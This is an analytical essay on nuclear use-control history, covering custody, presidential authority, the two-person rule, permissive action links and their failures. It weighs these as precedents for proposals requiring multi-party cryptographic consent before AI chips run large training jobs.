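# Nuclear use-control arrangements as a precedent for shared authority over AI compute

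## What it means to divide control over a dangerous capability

Nuclear use control is the set of rules, people and devices that determine who can use a nuclear weapon and when. It includes rules against being alone with a warhead, coded locks inside the warhead, and agreements about which country's soldiers guard it. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) gives the aim as allowing authorized use and preventing, or at least delaying, unauthorized use. Since the 1950s, nuclear states have used such arrangements to split control of a weapon among officers, commands and, in some cases, allied governments.

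Developers train the largest AI systems on thousands of specialized chips, and several AI policy proposals would make those chips run only with the consent of more than one party. The proposals cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. Whether the precedent holds depends on which nuclear arrangement is meant, because "control" can mean several different things.

### Four things people call control

President Harry Truman was shocked when officials briefed him on the American atomic stockpile on April 3, 1947. There were about thirteen bombs, none of them assembled, and no competent team was available to assemble them. By law the bombs belonged to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the president could order an atomic attack, but the Commission held the bombs and no one was in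 a position to drop one at short notice.

Custody is physical possession and guarding. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on the arsenal, defines it as responsibility for controlling the transfer and movement of weapons and their parts, and access to them. In 1948 the military's liaison committee listed six custody duties, including accounting for the weapons, protecting them in storage, inspecting them and repairing them, but it did not list a right to fire them.

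Legal authority to order use is a separate matter, and in the United States it belongs to the president alone. This is largely a policy tradition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, and the National Security Council first wrote it down in 1948. The Congressional Research Service notes that the president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

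Whoever can set off a weapon, with or without permission, has the technical ability to use it. Narang (2019), in *A NEW FRAMEWORK FOR THINKING ABOUT REGIONAL NC3?*, argues that every nuclear state gives its soldiers this ability at some point, since they have to do the firing, and that states differ mainly in when they do so. A British missile submarine carries everything its crew needs to launch, so the crew has the ability throughout the patrol, but it has the authority only under an order or an instruction left in advance.

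A person can also have the power to prevent use without being able to order or fire anything. As late as January 1969, state National Guard units manned more than half of the active air defense units in the continental United States, which included nuclear-armed Nike Hercules missiles. Guardsmen were not employees of the Department of Defense and so could not have custody of the warheads. At each site, a separate US detachment controlled access to the warhead's arming plug. The detachment did not run the missile battery, but the battery could not arm a warhead without the detachment's cooperation.

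Whoever has legal custody of a weapon may not have the power to prevent its use. Around 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission still had legal custody of the bombs at a storage site named Baker, where it kept eleven people. The military had about five hundred there, including some two hundred guards, and they did the inspection and maintenance. If the five hundred had stopped cooperating, the eleven could probably have done little about it.

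### The always/never dilemma

A nuclear weapon is supposed to work every time the proper authority orders it and never otherwise. Peter Feaver, whose *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) studies civilian control over the American arsenal, called this the always/never dilemma, because serving one aim can harm the other. "Never" covers accidents as well as disobedience. Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, a study of command in newer nuclear states, gives the example of a US Air Force crew that loaded six nuclear weapons onto a bomber by mistake in 2007. It carried them from North Dakota to Louisiana, where they lay unprotected on the runway for about ten hours before anyone noticed.

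Predelegation, which means giving subordinates permission in advance to use weapons in stated circumstances, shows the conflict between "always" and "never". In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorized American commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain cases when there was no time to get a decision from the president. This helps with "always", because the weapons can still be used if an enemy destroys Washington. It harms "never" because, as Feaver and Geers explain in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, the commander must already have everything that goes into a valid launch order. A lock whose code stays in Washington would therefore defeat the purpose. But a commander who has everything needed can also send an order that the president never approved, and the crews who receive it cannot distinguish it from an approved one.

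Extra layers of approval make a rogue launch harder, but they also take time, and a genuine order can get lost at any of them.

Arceneaux claims that any effort to make an arsenal more reliable weakens its safeguards, and that any added safeguard makes the arsenal more vulnerable to a first strike, which seems too strong if taken literally. Some American warheads use an explosive so insensitive that accidental detonation is very unlikely. It is heavier and bulkier than the ordinary kind, but it does not slow down an order. The dilemma applies fully to measures that put another person, code or message between the order and the weapon, and dividing control consists of such measures.

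How much a state loses by dividing control over its nuclear weapons depends on how reliably it demands that they fire when ordered. American leaders in the Cold War wanted forces that could strike a huge range of Soviet targets on very short notice, even after a surprise attack, and that would never have a serious accident. Sagan studied accidents and near-accidents in the American arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and concluded that the military "have been asked to do the impossible". China seems to have asked for less. On Narang's reading, it is prepared to absorb a nuclear strike before it retaliates, so it can wait until very late in a war before giving its rocket forces the ability to fire.

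Feaver and Geers add a third requirement, that civilians control nuclear weapons more tightly than any others. The rule "never without authorization" means little until someone has settled who can give authorization, and even a fully authorized order can be dangerous.

### Whom each division guards against

One way to divide control is between people in a single chain of command. The American two-person rule requires at least two screened people whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, each of whom knows the task well enough to catch a wrong step by the other. This guards against a thief, a rogue officer or a mistake by one person. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) uses nuclear launch as an example of a general design principle. Once two keys are in separate hands, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. The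 principle offers no protection against a superior whom both key holders obey. Two officers who receive a valid and lawful order from the president both have a duty to carry it out.

Control can also be split between levels or branches of one government, where the usual fear is that the armed forces will act before their political leaders decide to. One example is a lock on a weapon in the field whose code stays with higher command. Another is the American arrangement of 1946, which gave the bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission and left the planning and flying to the military. The generals disliked this arrangement. In their 1948 memorandum, they argued that when two authorities control a single function, someone may fail to act at the critical moment out of confusion rather than ill will. This "always" objection is serious. Truman turned them down that July because he considered custody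 of atomic weapons a proper function of the civil authorities.

The same law let the president direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defense required it. In the spring of 1951, the Commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, somehow learned that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for a small number of complete weapons, and he called the White House. Truman had already decided to approve the request when he invited Dean over on April 6. The Commission's custody had been a check on the generals but never on the president, and it lasted only as long as presidents wanted it to.

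Dividing control between governments guards against a whole state acting alone. When allied aircraft in NATO are assigned to carry American nuclear bombs, an American unit keeps custody of the bombs until the order comes. Under the 1996 procedure, NATO commanders send the order to the allied unit, and American commanders send it to the American custodians. The custodians hand over a weapon only when a valid order has arrived by both routes, so an ally cannot decide by itself to use an American bomb. A host country also worries that the foreign power will fire weapons from its soil without asking, and the dual-key missiles of the late 1950s were partly a response to that concern.

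A president could settle the quarrel between the Commission and the generals with a letter, but two sovereign governments have no common superior. Their agreement therefore has to state in advance what happens when they disagree. Even then, the government whose soldiers are standing next to the weapon may be able to ignore the agreement.

### What happens when nobody answers

An authority to enable is the power to give the permission a system needs before it can run, while an authority to halt is the power to stop a system that otherwise runs. They differ in the default state, which is what the system does when no valid instruction arrives: a system that needs permission does not run, while one that can only be halted continues. A permissive action link, the coded lock in or on an American nuclear weapon, gives whoever has the code an authority to enable.

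Scholars of nuclear command say that a force fails safe if it is designed not to fire when communications break, and fails deadly if units that lose contact are likely to fire. Arceneaux adds that a force fails impotent when its leaders want it to fire but the broken chain of command prevents it. From the outside, this looks the same as failing safe. Whether not firing counts as a success or a disaster depends on what the parties wanted, and they may have wanted different things.

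Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that access in computer systems depend on permission. When such a mechanism is faulty, it tends to refuse people it should admit, who soon notice, whereas a faulty mechanism that works by excluding people tends to let them in, which can go unnoticed for a long time. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) similarly proposes a chip that would stop by itself unless it had recently received authorization. The paper's reason is more physical, because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

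### The comparison with AI computing

Proposals for shared control over AI chips mostly rely on the authority to enable the chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), chips would start a frontier training run only after all the designated parties had approved it cryptographically. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites permissive action links as a precedent for such a scheme, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it to the two-person rule.

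The likeness to the two-person rule is looser than it sounds. The two people at a missile site have the same employer and the same commander, and the rule exists to catch one of them going wrong. The parties who would sign for a training run might be regulators, outside auditors or rival governments, with nobody above them all. For governments, the nearer relative is the arrangement between allies, which has a different record and different ways of failing. Anyone who meets a claim of nuclear precedent should therefore put the same questions to the nuclear system and to the proposed one:

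1. Who must agree? What counts is the number of parties who could really refuse. If the danger is an order from the top, two officers under one commander amount to one party.
2. To what do they agree? Consent can cover a single launch, the handover of a weapon or a standing policy. For chips, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes licenses for particular actions, such as very large training runs, and also licenses for any use at all, which would amount to a remote off-switch.
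3. Who holds the object? A lock has to withstand whoever is in the room with it. Narang notes that permissive action links have always been a means of delaying unauthorized use, with no promise of preventing it for good.
4. What happens in silence? This includes how long a permission lasts once given, and what happens if someone withdraws it halfway through. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the difficulty in shared computers: letting a user finish may be unacceptable, and cutting the user off at once may do serious damage.
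5. Who can change the rules? Saltzer and Schroeder's method is to ask whether a given person can open a file, then whether that person can alter the list of those who may open it, then whether that person can alter who controls the list, and so on up. For the American stockpile in 1951 the trail ended at the president's desk.

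## Requiring two people to act together

The two-person rule divides control at the lowest level, between people standing next to the same weapon. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) extends the rule to the systems that carry weapons and to their critical parts, and requires more of the second person than being present.

### How the rule works

Each unit marks out no-lone zones, areas where nobody may work alone. The two people working in one must each know the task well enough to catch the other's mistakes, have safety training, be assigned to the task and be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program. Anyone who doesn't meet these requirements, such as a plumber fixing a pipe, counts as a visitor and may enter only with a qualified two-person team.

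Candidates for this work must pass screening under the Personnel Reliability Program. The unit reviews each candidate's background investigation, medical record and service record. After certification, supervisors keep watching for alcohol or drug abuse, negligence and signs of strain. Another U.S. Air Force rule uses the name Personnel Reliability Assurance Program and requires everyone with physical access to a weapon to qualify.

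Some pairs of cleared people do not count as a two-person team. Two people who hold only interim certification may not work together, and a guard who controls entry to a zone may not serve as the partner of someone inside it. A Department of Defense directive also bars people with "Sigma 14" access from any two-person team that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 is the Energy Department's label for information about how someone might deliberately set off a weapon without authorization.

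A violation occurs as soon as a lone person in the zone has the opportunity to tamper, even if that person touches nothing. The U.S. Air Force allows exceptions in emergencies that immediately threaten people or the weapon's security, but it does not count a war-plan exercise as an emergency.

Seals reveal tampering that happens when nobody is watching. Only two-person teams may install and check them, and the people who store unused seals may not install them. On aircraft, crews check the seals before and after any work nearby, except during an alert, when they put off the first check until afterwards. This exception reflects the always/never dilemma, because the Air Force gives priority to having the bomber ready when a launch order may be minutes away.

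### When both people make the same mistake

A second checker helps most when the two people fail independently. Suppose each misses a wrong step one time in a hundred. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same step one time in ten thousand. But if a tenth of those misses come from a shared cause, such as a work sheet with the wrong entry, both will miss it about one time in a thousand, and a third checker who reads the same sheet will hardly help. These numbers are only an illustration, but people who share a habit, a pressure or a false belief do tend to fail together, an effect called correlated failure.

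Far more than two people missed the nuclear warheads that were mistakenly flown from North Dakota to Louisiana in August 2007. Airmen at Minot Air Force Base were loading twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber for a routine transfer to Barksdale Air Force Base. The missiles hung on two pylons, six to each, and all of them should have carried dummy warheads, but the six on one pylon still had nuclear ones. The crew at the storage building did not examine them properly, and neither did the crew that towed them away. Staff at the control center did not look up the pylon's record. Before takeoff, the navigator inspected only the pylon with the dummies. Airmen at Barksdale realized the warheads were nuclear about thirty-six hours after the missiles had left storage.

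Everyone at Minot believed the missiles were harmless, and anyone who skipped a check could assume somebody earlier had done it. The belief also meant that the two-person rule was not applied, since nobody sets up a no-lone zone around a missile that looks like a dummy. A person who read the markings on each missile without having seen the schedule would probably have caught the error, but more sign-offs from people who shared the belief would not have.

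Pressure can undermine a two-person rule just as a false belief can. In January 2014, the Air Force disclosed that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on monthly proficiency tests. These officers work in pairs in underground launch centers. One had sent answers to sixteen others, and seventeen more admitted knowing about it. By the end of the month, the Air Force had implicated 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers. The passing mark was 90 percent, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so officers felt they needed 100. Deborah Lee James, then secretary of the Air Force, blamed a climate of stress and fear around the tests.

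With those figures, a two-officer crew drawn at random had about a 23 percent chance of consisting of two implicated officers. Such a crew may still have been able to do its job, and the great majority of launch officers passed when the Air Force quickly retested them. The seventeen who knew and kept quiet are more worrying, because the two-person rule depends on people stopping and reporting a colleague who does something wrong, and the screening had certified officers who would not do so.

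An inspector can start by checking the records for who holds which certification, which pairs worked together, who keeps the seals, and what the unit did about the last broken seal. Years without a reported violation in a busy unit should raise suspicion, because it is more likely that people aren't reporting violations than that none occurred. Uniformly perfect test scores should also raise suspicion.

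An inspector cannot tell from the records whether the second person really checks. The inspector has to watch the work and ask where each person's information comes from. If both read the same sheet, their two signatures amount to a single check. The inspector can also plant an error, such as a training missile with the wrong marking, and count how often the second person stops the job. The inspector can also ask what happened to the last airman who stopped a job. If that airman got the blame for the delay, the next one will probably stay silent.

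### What a launch crew checks

The same principle governs the launch of a land-based missile. The Federation of American Scientists describe the sequence, partly from press accounts:

1. The president chooses a strike and proves his identity to a command center, normally the one in the Pentagon, with a code from a card that he or his military aide carries. The code identifies the president and does nothing else.
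2. The command center turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that prove the message genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. This can take as little as a minute.
3. In each launch center, two officers receive the message, open a locked safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message.
4. If the codes match, the officers enter the number of the strike plan and unlock the missiles.
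5. At the set time, they turn their launch keys simultaneously. The switches are too far apart for one person to turn both.

Land-based missiles can launch two minutes after the order arrives, and nobody can recall them. A submarine launch takes about fifteen minutes and reportedly requires four officers to take part.

The second officer in the launch center can catch a forged message, a misread code or a partner who has gone mad. Together with the locks and codes, this check makes a launch without a president's order very unlikely. But the message gives no reason for the order, and the officers cannot tell whether enemy missiles are on their way, so they have no basis for deciding whether the order is lawful or wise. Peter Feaver, a scholar of civilian control of the military, told a Senate committee in 2017 that crews presume an order is legal if it comes through the chain of command from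 a competent authority. One officer's refusal would not necessarily prevent a launch, because two of the five crews in a squadron are enough to launch its fifty missiles.

The Air Force firmly enforced this division of labor in the case of Major Harold Hering, a decorated Vietnam veteran who had flown rescue helicopters. In late 1973, while training as a missile officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, he asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course, and a board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know the answer. Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being. He lost his appeal and left the service.

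The Air Force had reason not to want launch officers to answer Hering's question for themselves. A crew that knows nothing about the crisis cannot judge the president's state of mind, and if every crew tried, an enemy might doubt that the missiles would ever be launched. But these reasons justify only moving the check higher up, where people know more, and Hering had asked whether anyone at that level performed it.

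### A second person for the president

Presidential authority over the bomb began as a restraint on the military. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, reported that another bomb would be ready for use in suitable weather after August 17 or 18. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, replied by hand that no one was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Until then, the military had been following a standing order to drop bombs as they became ready, and the generals had not needed the president's consent for each one.

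The rule that lets a president order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement once served to stop generals from acting without the president. During the Cold War, the usual argument for it became the need to decide quickly. A missile from Russia could arrive in about thirty minutes, and one from a submarine in perhaps half that. According to some analysts' estimates in the Congressional Research Service summary, this leaves a president less than ten minutes to decide.

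Some people above the launch crews would know enough to object. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told the Federation of American Scientists that an unprompted order would raise questions. Officers would ask the president for more information before saying "no", though they would have to refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects that legal doubts would lead to consultation and changes in the order more often than to refusal. An officer who refuses also takes a personal risk, since disobeying a lawful order in wartime can carry the death penalty.

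The check is weakest in a war. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, is not very worried about a president who goes mad in peacetime, but he sees little protection against one who is "erratic in a war". The law also permits very destructive strikes in wartime. On Weaver's reading, a strike that killed seven million Russian civilians could be proportionate if planners showed that it would save 170 million Americans.

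Senior officials have reportedly tried twice to add their own check on a president's power to order a nuclear launch. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Richard Nixon's behavior, told military officials to come to him or to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. In early 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if President Donald Trump did so. Milley later explained to Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. He could join the conference that authenticates an order and make sure the president understood the consequences, but he had no veto.

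Both men asked subordinates to do something the subordinates had no duty to do. If an officer had phoned Milley and the president had insisted, there may have been little Milley could lawfully do. A designer should give such arrangements almost no weight, even if they might have worked at the time.

Several bills would put the check into law, but they give the second party different roles. The bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025 would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had expressly authorized it under a declaration of war. A strike counts as first use when the United States has not confirmed a nuclear attack on itself or its allies, according to The Lobby News' *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025). Representative Scott Peters's bill of May 2025 gives the role to the defense secretary. Under the text before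 the U.S. Congress, the president decides that a first strike is in the country's best interests, and the secretary must certify to congressional leaders, no more than seven days beforehand, that the decision is "valid and legal". The requirement does not apply in a declared war, among other exceptions. An earlier bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 8902* (2022), would have required the secretary only to notify Congress before carrying out an order without a declaration of war.

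Peters's bill thus leaves the president to judge whether a strike is wise. The secretary would confirm that the order is genuine, as the launch crew does, and also that it is lawful. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a similar division in 2017. Except under enemy attack, the defense secretary would certify that the order is valid and the attorney general would certify that it is legal.

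The war with Iran in 2026 gave these proposals new urgency. Peters (2026), in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, argued that certification would prevent a reckless first strike without weakening the country's defense. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, saw in the president many of the psychological traits that could lead someone to use nuclear weapons unwisely, so they wanted Congress and senior officials to act as a check.

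The Federation of American Scientists rejects a general requirement for a second official's consent. The official might be dead or out of reach during an attack, or might disagree with the president and leave the country unable to respond. A veto for an unelected appointee is also hard to reconcile with the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. According to the Federation's *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS*, it is unresolved whether Congress can limit the launch power at all.

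The danger that nobody could respond to an attack is a strong objection to requiring consent for every launch. It is much weaker against bills that cover only first strikes, because a missing signature would usually delay an attack the United States was choosing to start. However, a president might want to strike first because an enemy seems about to launch, and officials could lose minutes arguing over whether the exception for an enemy attack applies.

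Choosing the second person is harder. Congress is independent of the president but slow, and it can hardly debate a surprise strike in public. The defense secretary and the attorney general can be reached quickly, but the president appoints them and can dismiss them, so their judgment may fail along with the president's. Schlesinger, also an appointee, did try to act as a check, but a president who wants a signature can keep replacing the person who has to give it. In October 1973, Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general refused and resigned, and so did his deputy. The next in line, Robert Bork, signed the dismissal letter that evening.

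## Locking the weapon itself: permissive action links

A two-person rule protects a weapon only while both people follow it. A permissive action link (PAL) builds part of the control into the weapon, as a lock that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. American laboratories developed PALs in the early 1960s, mainly because the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe and some officials doubted that Americans really controlled them.

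The people beside the weapon do not know the code. A headquarters elsewhere keeps it and sends it along with permission to fire. Later types lock up after a limited number of wrong entries. If a hypothetical lock allowed ten tries at a six-digit code, a thief would have one chance in 100,000 of guessing it. Some later types also let the custodians disable a weapon they are about to lose.

### Custody on paper

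Fred Iklé of RAND, then an Air Force think tank, made an early proposal for such locks in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958). He also wanted more use of sensors that stop a warhead from arming in storage or in an accident. In a passage that Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reprints, he recalled that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon and could have set it off. He had therefore recommended that two people always be in charge of critical controls and that coded locks protect the weapons and missiles. By his account, General Curtis LeMay heard of the study and ordered a "blizzard of actions" to carry out every recommendation.

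That gives the Air Force too much credit for the locks. Three years later, engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, were still recommending coded controls as something new. Their October 1961 report, which the National Security Archive (2022) published, also called for a two-person rule. William Stevens, who finished the report, had also noticed that the military's training manuals were detailed enough to teach a malicious insider how the weapons worked. He wanted the manuals to include fewer details and go to fewer people.

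The political pressure for locks came from Congress, which worried more about allies than about madmen. In November and December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. The Atomic Energy Act required the United States to keep possession of its weapons in peacetime. But allied aircraft stood on the runways with American bombs aboard, and the Defense Department had left much of the guarding to the host nations. Chet Holifield, who led the group, told a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that for all practical purposes the allies had custody and the American share was token.

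The committee also felt the Pentagon had misled it. Congress had loosened the law in 1958 after officials testified that nuclear components would stay separate from the aircraft and missiles that carried them. According to James Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, "fictions" had already developed between the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon over who had custody at home, and the committee now had to ask whether the same fictions applied abroad. The eleven custodians at the Baker storage site had been in a similar position around 1950, but the five hundred other people there were Americans.

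Holifield feared sabotage and espionage in countries with unstable governments. During the trip, Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, suggested an electronic device with a master control in American hands to protect the weapons against seizure or what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". By the time of the hearing in September 1962, gunmen had put seven bullets through President Charles de Gaulle's car, and Holifield said he did not know who might come to power in France if such an attack succeeded.

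About 500 American warheads were in Europe for allied forces when John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more, but only until plans for the locks were under way. On May 1, 1962, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric told the committee that the president had approved about a thousand more warheads and that they would go out before anyone had installed a lock. Gilpatric conceded that the United States had acted in the wrong order. It had sold its allies the aircraft and missiles, and now felt bound to supply the warheads.

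At the same meeting, a committee staff member asked whether the government would publish how it kept custody of the bombs on alert aircraft. According to *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), officials answered that they had done so in general terms. They came close to admitting the committee's charge when they added that more detail would be undesirable, at least until the lock had made American custody more effective.

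### Wiesner's five options

Kennedy had asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, what locks would cost and how quickly the Atomic Energy Commission could install them. Wiesner replied on May 29, 1962, in a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He pointed out that the government had not decided what it wanted a lock to do, and listed four possible aims, from the easiest to the hardest:

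1. Stop a single deranged person.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Keep American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that has seized it.

Wiesner thought existing precautions already partly met the first aim, and that the lock would add further, probably decisive, protection. The lock would also deter units from firing without permission. His review did not cover whether it satisfied the law. The equipment of 1962 could not meet the fourth aim, which called for a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

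He costed five programs, each wider than the one before.

| Option | Weapons that would get a lock | Installation complete | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| III | All weapons for allied forces, British ones included | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
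| IV | The same, plus weapons for American forces in NATO, except those based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | The same, plus American weapons in Britain and on carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose the fifth. His order of June 6, 1962, National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), committed the government to locks on all weapons in NATO commands, "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces". It also started urgent research on more advanced devices.

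Option III would have covered every weapon an ally might fire, for less than half the cost. The other $13.2 million was for weapons that only Americans would handle, so Kennedy was paying for protection against his own forces as well as allied ones. The committee had not asked for this, and Holifield said the executive branch had gone further than committee members expected. He added that locks on weapons aboard American ships might cause delay for no benefit.

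Even option V left the Davy Crockett unlocked, because Wiesner had no lock to offer for it. The weapon was so small that troops might carry it close to the front, where the enemy would be more likely to overrun it than most other weapons and its crew would have more reason to fire early.

The project received the highest national priority in March 1963, but it did not go entirely to plan. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a July 1964 Pentagon letter about a "modified installation" of the devices.

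### The Joint Chiefs' objection

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, made the case to the committee in September 1962. He accepted that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon, but he was much more reluctant to put them on weapons strictly in American hands. He said communications in a nuclear war would be tenuous. If an explosion destroyed a headquarters or a link failed, a lock rushed into service could leave American troops with weapons that did not work.

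Wiesner had already answered this in May, arguing that the mechanism was simple and would not make the weapons themselves less reliable. A weapon would stay locked if the number never arrived, but a unit already needed an order to fire, and headquarters could send the number wherever it could send the order. If circumstances demanded it, headquarters could also give the number in advance to the American custodian in the field, which would make the weapon as ready as it had been without a lock.

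The first part of the reply is strong. American commanders in Europe already had orders not to fire, or even make final preparations to fire, without specific authority from the top American command there. A unit that obeyed this order would not have fired after losing contact, with or without a lock. A lock removed only the ability to fire without permission, so Lemnitzer's objection was strongest if the Joint Chiefs expected some units to do that. State Department lawyers had suspected this a year earlier, when they read a paper in which the Chiefs declared the existing arrangements satisfactory. In the State Department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961), they wrote that the general tenor of the Chiefs' paper suggested commanders under attack would fire almost automatically, without waiting for the president.

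One version of the objection is reasonable, and it concerns predelegation. A commander who had Eisenhower's advance permission to use nuclear weapons would also need the codes. Giving the commander the codes is workable, but it leaves the president with less control than the lock appears to provide.

The second part of Wiesner's reply, about handing out the numbers early, is weaker because it meets the objection by giving up the control. Headquarters would be most tempted to release the numbers when war looked close and the telephone lines looked vulnerable, which is also when a frightened or overrun unit is most likely to fire on its own.

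### How many people a code stands for

A PAL accepts the correct code whether three officials agreed to send it or a single officer copied it out of a safe. A two-person rule requires two people at the weapon but relies on them to comply. American practice usually combines the two, and people who cite PALs as a precedent for shared authority sometimes attribute the two-person requirement to the lock instead of the rule.

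The number of parties who must consent therefore depends on who has the code. In October 1961, Secretary of State Dean Rusk described the lock to Kennedy in *NATO Nuclear Safeguards* as a combination lock whose custodians would learn the combination only when someone authorized firing. Under that arrangement, firing requires both headquarters and the unit. In Wiesner's fallback, the custodial officer already has the number, so the unit can fire without headquarters. The lock is the same in both cases, and an inspector looking at the weapon would see no difference.

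An owner who wants a lock to require two people's consent has to split the code so that each person knows only part of it. If each knows the whole code, either can release the weapon alone. But more than one headquarters needs a copy, in case an enemy destroys one of them. Each spare copy helps ensure that the weapon can be used when ordered, which is the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, but it also adds someone who can release the weapon without the others. If one code opens many weapons, a single leak exposes all of them. Wiesner noted that each weapon could have its own number, but that this would require a more complicated system for sending the numbers.

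A headquarters can veto the weapon's use only until it sends the code. After that, it can order the recipients to stop, but the code they have will still work until someone changes the lock.

Officials settled these questions late. In 1962, engineers at Sandia and Livermore were working to goals they had set themselves, because nobody in the government had told them what level of command would keep the code. They could build a lock without knowing this, but they could not say whom it would restrain. Designers of a chip that runs only on a signed license can end up in the same position if they leave it to others to decide who holds the signing keys.

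Americans held all the codes for NATO's weapons. The lock therefore kept an ally from firing without Washington's consent, but gave the ally no way to stop Washington from firing. An ally that wanted a say needed another control, such as its own key.

### Missing, late and empty locks

NSAM 160 covered weapons in Europe, but American missile submarines had no equivalent for decades. For other weapons on its ships, the Navy had long insisted on a removable part that the local commander kept until the decision to fire. According to Stevens's history of the subject, which the National Security Archive obtained, the Navy considered even this unacceptable for submarine missiles because it reduced readiness. The crew was therefore the main control. A safety review of the Polaris A-3 missile found that a crew member with the right knowledge could tamper with the system and cause a launch, and the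 Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes.

In 1992 a federal commission recommended that submarine crews need a message from outside the boat to use their missiles. The new system was fully in place by October 1, 1997, thirty-five years after Kennedy's order. Submarines are the hardest case for a code held elsewhere because they hide and are hard to reach with messages. The Navy still eventually accepted such a lock, so the readiness objection cannot have been as absolute as it sounded.

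Britain has said very little about its own weapons. Gower (2020), a former naval officer who helped to manage the current command arrangements, writes that every facet of them was secret until a BBC radio programme in December 2008. In March 1995 Lord Kennet asked the government whether its new Trident missiles would have coded locks "like all United States nuclear weapons systems", and who would control them. The government replied that it did not comment in detail, but that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent" (Hansard, 1995). Kennet was wrong about the United States, because its submarines did not yet have their locks either.

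British submarine crews can launch without a code from shore, which suits a small force that must be able to retaliate after London is destroyed. A code held in London could be lost with the city, and a code held in Washington would end the independence that ministers kept asserting. Britain therefore relies on the crew, and gives up the protection that a code held ashore would provide against an unauthorized launch by them.

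The most instructive failure concerns a lock that existed, on the Minuteman, a land-based American missile. On such missiles, the launch system contains the lock that matters during an alert. The permissive action links in the warheads protect them in transit and storage, and technicians unlock them before fitting the warheads to the missile, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. In August 1963, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed the decision on whether Minuteman should have a permissive link until a feasibility report was ready.

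Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a prominent critic of nuclear policy. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he wrote that the missiles were fitted with locks, but that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had quietly set every lock to eight zeros. The launch checklist required crews to check that no other digit had been dialed in. When Blair told Robert McNamara, who as defense secretary in the 1960s had personally made sure the locks were installed, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

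When the House Armed Services Committee asked about the story, the military replied that no code of eight zeros had ever enabled a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. According to a 1973 technical manual, the code switches were set to zero under normal conditions, and the launch checklist from that time has no step for entering a code. Instructions for inserting an unlock code first appear in the March 1978 manual. The best evidence is the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a program to end each launch center's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the center. The crew would then receive the code only in the launch order.

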